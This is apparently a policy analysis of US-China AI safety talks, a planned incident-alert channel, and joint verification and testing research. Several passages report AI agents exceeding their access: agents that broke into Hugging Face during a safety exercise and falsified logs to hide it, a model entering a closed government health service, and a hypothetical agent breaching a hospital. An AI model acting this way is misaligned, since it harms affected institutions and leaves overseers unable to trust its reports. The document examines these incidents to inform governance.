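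Trump met Xi in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day he told reporters in Washington that the two of them were "going to do some joint guardrails", but he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention guardrails. It reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI, and for AI to stay under human control. Trump may have been describing the same exchange. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, which might eventually cover AI.

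Bessent reported the military understanding in a television interview on 20 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but could be acceptable under the second. China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons in its 2018 paper to the United Nations also shows how much such wording matters. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding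 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

### The session due in November

It is unclear whether the next session of the dialogue took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks. In a 24 November column on the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri still treated it as upcoming. As of early December, neither government seems to have published an account of a session on that date.

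The officials may have met without announcing it, though Xinhua reported the September session almost at once. They may also have postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and a delay until then would be easy to explain. The Korea Times more generously interpreted the promised "exchange" as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, they kept the promise, but the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for AI.

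### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent that gets onto the internet and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The Chinese authorities see an intrusion from American addresses and have to decide whether it is an attack. A warning from Washington could calm them, but several things have to happen before anyone can send it.

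The company has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules exist only in part. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Those deadlines are long for a hotline, and the law mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a quiet break-in might not count. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The hospital would probably have to report under those rules, but they weren't written for a Chinese laboratory whose model misbehaves during a test.

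Washington then has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to pass on, and the two governments have published no threshold. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

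VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. The United States would have had to warn China under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's. In June 2026, an OpenAI model also entered a closed part of an Australian government health data service, and neither threshold clearly covers incidents in a third country.

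A low threshold would produce many warnings, and officials might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the two sides might rarely use the channel, and it might then fail when they needed it. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would treat accidents during research separately from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

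Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff to answer alerts, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new agency. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that several Chinese departments might have to coordinate, because AI affects so many sectors. As of mid-November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

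Secrecy is probably the hardest part. To convince Beijing that the hospital break-in was an accident, American officials might have to reveal that the company has an unreleased model capable of such a break-in, and perhaps which software flaw it used. The company wouldn't want competitors to know about the model, and spy agencies on both sides would want to know about the flaw. If the Americans reveal too little, the Chinese may think the warning is a cover story. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

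None of the four parts is known to be in place between the two governments. They have agreed to set up a channel, but in November Bessent still described it as being established. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, listed much the same missing pieces in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to first define what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen if a side failed to report. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could try out such arrangements before Washington did.

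### Warnings, testing and military use

Besides the channel, Bessent wants to discuss how companies test their models. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He has also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the risk that AI could give non-state groups cyber and biological weapons. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary didn't list these topics. Abiri's column nonetheless proposes a similar topic for the next round, what developers must do before they release a system.

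Nobody in the talks has proposed joint basic research, and experts told VOA that they didn't expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. The agenda item closest to science is comparing test methods, which could lead to research projects later but doesn't require any new joint research. The talks resemble Xi's 2018 letter, which also offered cooperation mainly on security, law and governance.

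In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight weeks later, on the day they met in Shenzhen, new American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers took effect. China's foreign and commerce ministries had already objected to the limits. The timing may have been accidental, but American officials evidently see no contradiction between talking to China about AI and making it harder for Chinese companies to build it.

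### Whether the two sides can agree on more

David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to Trump, is the most sceptical. He compared AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when Washington could check what Moscow was doing. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was discussing an agreement to slow AI development, and his objection to that is serious. Satellites can't photograph a training run the way they can a missile silo, and a side that cheated could gain a lot.

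The objection is much weaker against an incident channel. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would be no worse off than it is now without a channel. A false warning could do more damage, but officials could still check it against other evidence. Sam Bresnick of CSET has an even more modest goal that requires no verification. He wants each government to explain what risks it sees and what it can do about them within its own system.

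Bessent supports both talks and competition with China. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that talks and competition can be kept so separate. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel in New York, he said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

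Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, thought before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible and unnecessary. She argued that Trump and Xi only had to admit that AI endangers both countries, which would give their officials political room to work. They have now roughly done that. If she is right, the two governments should make some practical arrangements in the next few months, and the first test is whether they assign staff to the channel.

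Chinese officials are generally warmer about talks than American ones, but they set conditions. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said in September that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. The same week, the account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that substantive talks would be possible only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies. After the summit, the account reported more optimism than a few months earlier and said the Chinese negotiators had left specific questions for November because time was short. Zhou Bo, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, was less demanding. He suggested a mechanism for AI-related crises, with clear conditions for using it, and said talking was good in itself.

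The leaders of American AI companies want to stay ahead of China and also hold safety talks with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their models in China and call preserving the American lead a matter of national security. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in an essay. He wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and slow China's progress, but also wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering", and Global Times called his proposals a Cold War playbook.

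Amodei's two aims are consistent if he fears both an accident and a Chinese victory. But China has little reason to accept a speed limit from people who also want it to stay behind, since the limit would preserve their lead. Amodei said that agreeing on one would probably be very difficult. Warnings about accidents don't change either country's position in the race, which probably explains why the governments have made more progress on the channel for them than on anything else.

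### Calls for a wider agreement

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. China's stated position is closer to his than America's is. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo as saying that the UN should have a central role. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, in the same week that he promised guardrails with Xi. He may accept limits he negotiates with one rival but not limits that many countries write together.

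Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies issued on 9 November. According to The Next Web, its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not. Some American companies have promised to share alerts with foreign governments, although the US and China have not yet agreed on what an alert should contain.

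## Prospects for joint research on AI safety

Official talks between the United States and China include no joint research, but scientists in the two countries have worked together for years on technical AI safety, which is research in computer science and related fields on making AI systems reliable and controllable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign author, though, so even the largest partner contributed to only a small share of them.

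### What the two sides already do together

No later count of joint US-China safety papers seems to exist. The nearest substitute is *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers research on bias in AI systems, a neighbouring field. It found that American researchers wrote 29 papers with colleagues in Britain, 17 with colleagues in Canada, 14 with colleagues in Germany and 13 with colleagues in China. China's fourth place looks worse than its record in safety, but Chinese and German authors each had 60 papers in the data, so Americans worked with the two countries about equally often relative to their output. A simple measure of collaboration intensity gives 8.5% for China, 9.2% for Germany and 16.5% for Britain.

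Neither country does much safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers worldwide published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. About 30% had American authors and 12% had Chinese ones. ETO used a broad definition of safety. It left out articles published only in Chinese, so the Chinese share may be too low.

Chinese work on the dangers of the most advanced models has grown. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted nearly 15 such papers a month in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia's newer finding that monthly output rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Americans therefore have more potential partners. Chinese companies have been slower. Only five of ten leading developers published safety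 test results with any of their releases over the past year.

Some joint work has involved people close to the Chinese leadership. In 2023 researchers at Peking University and co-authors at Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge and other universities published a long survey of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One author was Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018.

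The joint projects announced in 2025 and 2026 mostly produced policy documents. For example, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford group published a report in March 2025 on AI safety as a global public good. American and Chinese institutes do not seem to have announced a joint programme of safety experiments in that period, though individual professors must have run some joint experiments for their papers.

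### Two cases from the Cold War

Bucknall and colleagues use the Cold War to explain why rivals share safety work. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A Soviet accident could have started a war that destroyed American cities, so a safer Soviet arsenal was in America's interest. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the warheads worked.

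The other case was a real experiment. In 1974 the two governments signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could tell whether the Soviets were complying. Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the tremor it caused:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

The constant *a* depends on the rock. The hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shocks better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion registered roughly 0.4 magnitude units higher there. An American who applied the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would have concluded that its yield was about three times the limit.

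In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion on the spot. They lowered a cable into a hole beside the device and calculated the size of the explosion from the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable. Both sides could compare this measurement with readings from their distant seismometers, and neither had to show the other how its warheads worked. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for checking compliance.

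Scientists outside government had moved first in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site. That agreement is a good precedent for today's unofficial contacts, although the governments still took 14 years to go from signing the treaty to holding the joint experiment.

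Locks on nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent for cooperation on AI safety. A lock is separate from the bomb, and improving it doesn't make the bomb more powerful. Many AI safety methods, however, change the model itself and can make it more useful, including to a rival.

### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working on AI safety with a rival.

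Joint safety research could raise AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers developed it partly so that AI systems would do what people want, and it then helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots.

Joint safety research could help the country that is behind more than the one in the lead. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, a study of how an AI system might attack a power grid would have to describe the grid's weak points. A partner could also exploit the project by hiding a flaw in shared software or misusing shared computers.

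They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Raises capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
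| Evaluations (testing what models can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the best candidate for cooperation because they mostly record what is already widely known. Two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how a company should protect its models from theft, without revealing anything new to each other. But for the same reason, protocols involve little basic research. Writing them is also political, because governments and companies use standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese firms doing this in telecoms but consider such abuse exceptional.

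Verification scores almost as well and has far more unsolved scientific problems, so it is the better prospect for joint basic research. Checking a company's claim about its model reveals less than investigating the model from scratch. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with cameras of an agreed, limited resolution.

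Cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations is harder, though parts of both look manageable. A shared computing centre for testing models could just as easily be used to train dangerous ones. Shared testing software carries much less risk, and the British and Singaporean governments already release theirs for free.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't estimate the benefits of each area, so a low-risk topic could also be of little use. They all worked at Western institutions. A Chinese group might worry more about inspections, because an inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre could find some that American law was supposed to keep out.

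### Checking a limit on training

If the two governments agreed that no company would train a model above a certain size without telling the other side, inspectors would need a way to check whether a data centre was secretly training a larger one. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of the whole run. An inspector could later repeat short stretches of the training to check that they led from one snapshot to the next.

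The inspector wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a secret project uses a fraction p of the chips and the inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the project uses 1% of the chips, examining 300 would catch it about 95% of the time, whether the data centre has 30,000 chips or 300,000. This assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the inspector knows about every chip. Both assumptions need research. Open questions include whether a cheat could forge a convincing record of a training run that never happened, and how closely two genuine runs should match when different chips round numbers differently. Mathematicians and computer scientists could work on these questions together and publish everything.

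Joint research on ways to verify a company's declarations about its AI would not make a model more capable, and the rival would learn little that the company hadn't already declared. The bigger problem is that an inspector inside the building could see the company's chips and security systems. Researchers could avoid this for years by developing the verification methods on ordinary university computers. A partner might also hide a back door in the checking software that would let its own government pass every inspection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people to find flaws in it.

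### Testing models for help with biological weapons

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are just as important and much harder to share. One approach is an uplift study, in which researchers give two groups of novices the same laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If 10% of the novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

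A test for dangerous capabilities barely improves any model by itself. But testers have to get the best possible performance out of the model, and the techniques for doing so work on other tasks too. For example, testers and developers both tell models to think step by step. A rival could also use a good test to measure its own progress towards a dangerous model.

The worst problem is that designing the test requires sensitive knowledge. To choose the tasks, biologists have to decide which steps in making a weapon are difficult for a novice, and a list of those steps would help anyone who wanted to make one. Government scientists would also reveal to a rival what they know and which threats worry them. If the partners tested unreleased models, perhaps with the safeguards removed, one side would have to give the other access to models it normally guards closely.

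Researchers from both countries could still work together on testing methods, such as how many volunteers a reliable test needs or how to detect that a model has seen the questions in its training data. Bucknall and colleagues think this more basic research is less likely to leak secrets. The countries could then coordinate their testing, with each using its own private questions on its own models and reporting only the results.

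Americans have a direct interest in the safety of Chinese models, because anyone in the United States can download many of them. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. An American group that showed Moonshot how to fix this would also protect Americans.

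### Where the two sides meet

Several unofficial channels bring American and Chinese safety researchers together. They have produced statements, a glossary and research agendas, but the shared experiments have taken place in a group of government institutes that doesn't include China.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists from China and the West | Joint statements |
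| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | American and Chinese security experts | Glossary and policy proposals |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers from universities, companies and government institutes | Research agenda |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with a panel nominated by governments | Review of the evidence |
| Network of AI safety institutes | The United States and its partners, without China | Shared tests of AI models |

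The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together AI scientists from China and the West, began in October 2023. The scientists' first statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called for public and private funding of safety research and for wide sharing of its advances. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, one of which rules out systems that copy themselves without human approval. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, asked states to prepare for emergencies and to support independent research on verification. Later meetings took place in Shanghai and London.

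*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, as saying that many governments, including China's, had used these statements in drawing up policy. But Zhang takes part in the dialogues, and it is difficult to trace any particular Chinese rule to them.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is Track II, meaning that its participants don't bind their governments. It has met twelve times since October 2019, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Funding from private foundations helped it survive changes of president in Washington. Its glossary gives American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms side by side. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the dialogue with helping to prepare the official Geneva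 talks of 2024. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, published proposals on AI and nuclear command systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same phrase for different levels of automation.

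The Singapore Consensus comes closest to a plan for joint research. In 2025 *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, described it as the shared priorities of over 100 experts from 11 countries. The second edition, which followed a meeting in May 2026, had contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. Two months earlier, the NeurIPS dispute had cast doubt on whether Huawei scientists could submit a paper in the United States.

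*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, et al., 2026) calls for, among other things, harder tests of AI hacking skills, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models so that nobody can easily put it back, and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It argues that participants would lose little or no competitive advantage by sharing much of this research.

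The agreement among these documents is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because several of them share contributors. Sören Mindermann was a lead writer of the Singapore agenda, a co-author of the study by Bucknall and colleagues, which the agenda cites, and an adviser on the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, worked on all three. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to both the Singapore agenda and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A small group who trust each other is useful for starting joint work, but their agreement is weak evidence of what most AI researchers in either country think.

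Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report reviews existing research and contains no new experiments. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the US government commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version, although it had signed the previous year's report.

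Governments have run joint experiments on AI safety, but without China. In May 2024 the United States, nine other countries and the European Union promised to work together on the science of AI safety (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). China was not among them, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The network of safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul statement has tested models jointly, and the American and British institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

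China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that it gives prominent roles to Fu Ying, who had called for cooperation in 2018, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Li describes its members as closer to the state than their Western counterparts, which gives them influence at home but makes some foreigners wonder whose views they are hearing. A newer Chinese standards group might offer a practical link. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, reports that the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, suggested in March 2026 that countries recognise each other's test results. Both sides would have to trust the tests, and joint research on testing methods is a sensible way to build that trust.

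### Objections to joint safety research

Some critics fear that safety research will make a rival's models better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows that this can happen, but Chinese companies could learn that method from published papers, whether or not the papers had Chinese co-authors. Joint work on research that both sides plan to publish gives the rival only a head start and some practical experience. These advantages can matter for methods that change how a model behaves, but they matter much less for ways of checking a training record.

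A less familiar version of this worry is that Chinese officials may mean something different by safety. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that they worry more about political and social harm than about losing control of superhuman systems, and that Chinese companies think such systems are a long way off. A method that reliably makes a model refuse to discuss nerve gas could also make it refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square. This gives American scientists reason to avoid some projects, though Chinese censors might learn the same method from an ordinary publication. Chan also thinks the two countries share fears about cyberattacks and runaway systems. In September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the biological risks of AI.

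McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that an agreement limiting China's AI could not be verified and that China would be unlikely to keep it. He is probably right about the present, because the methods for checking training runs are immature, but that is a reason to research them jointly. This work doesn't require either government to promise anything, and if the methods fail, the two countries will find out before relying on them. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues similarly that the United States can benefit from joint safety work in general without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down.

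McGuire also thinks Beijing uses safety talks to seek access to American technology. His best evidence is China's protest against chip controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva. By his account, the United States sent technical experts to those talks and China sent diplomats. Chinese commentators suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back, and the Korea Times column suggests keeping the talks separate from the wider economic contest. Scientists who publish together are less exposed to both suspicions because their work doesn't require either country to stop anything. The Singapore meeting also attracted engineers and researchers from Chinese companies, an improvement on the Geneva talks. Still, a government could cite such meetings as proof of its good intentions and do nothing more.

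McGuire's alternative is a narrow dialogue and much tighter export controls. He estimates that the controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and that China would then have more reason to accept limits. He notes that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. But they didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviets had largely caught up. That history gives some support to crisis channels between unequal rivals, but less to McGuire's idea that a bigger gap leads to a better treaty. Tighter controls would also leave Chinese safety researchers with less computing power for studying large models.

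McGuire accepts that both countries want to keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands and that this will eventually require cooperation. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Research on verification and testing takes years, so it makes sense to start well before the governments are ready to use it.

### What joint safety work depends on

The scientists' dialogues depend on relationships formed when people moved between the two countries in earlier decades. Andrew Yao taught at Stanford and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004. Ya-Qin Zhang earned his doctorate in the United States and once ran Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Zhou Bowen worked at IBM's research division in America, and Xue Lan, another Chinese adviser on the Singapore agenda, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. They can talk frankly with Americans partly because they studied or worked with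 them. If fewer Chinese students come to the United States and fewer American companies run laboratories in China, the next generation of safety researchers will have fewer such relationships, though the effect on the dialogues may not appear for twenty years.

Joint papers matter because research on verification has to be done, not just called for in statements. Research-security rules make such collaboration harder for Americans with federal grants, and the National Science Foundation's planned limits on work with listed organisations would affect some of the Chinese institutions best placed to help. Private foundations can pay for a meeting of forty people in Venice or Shanghai, but replacing federal money for laboratories would be much more expensive.

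Safety researchers also need open-weight models. To find out why a model deceives its users, they often have to examine its internal workings, which outsiders can do only if the weights are open. If Beijing restricted its best models, or American universities avoided Chinese ones to protect their defence contracts, each side would know less about the models the other side's public uses.

Verification research would suffer most from a loss of open publication. Much of the mathematics could proceed under the fundamental research exclusion, because researchers would want to publish it. Building the checks into chips would be harder, because engineers would need details of chip designs that companies keep private, and sharing those with a Chinese partner could require an export licence. The two countries could start with the software, which anyone can inspect, and work on the chips separately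 until their governments reach an agreement worth verifying.
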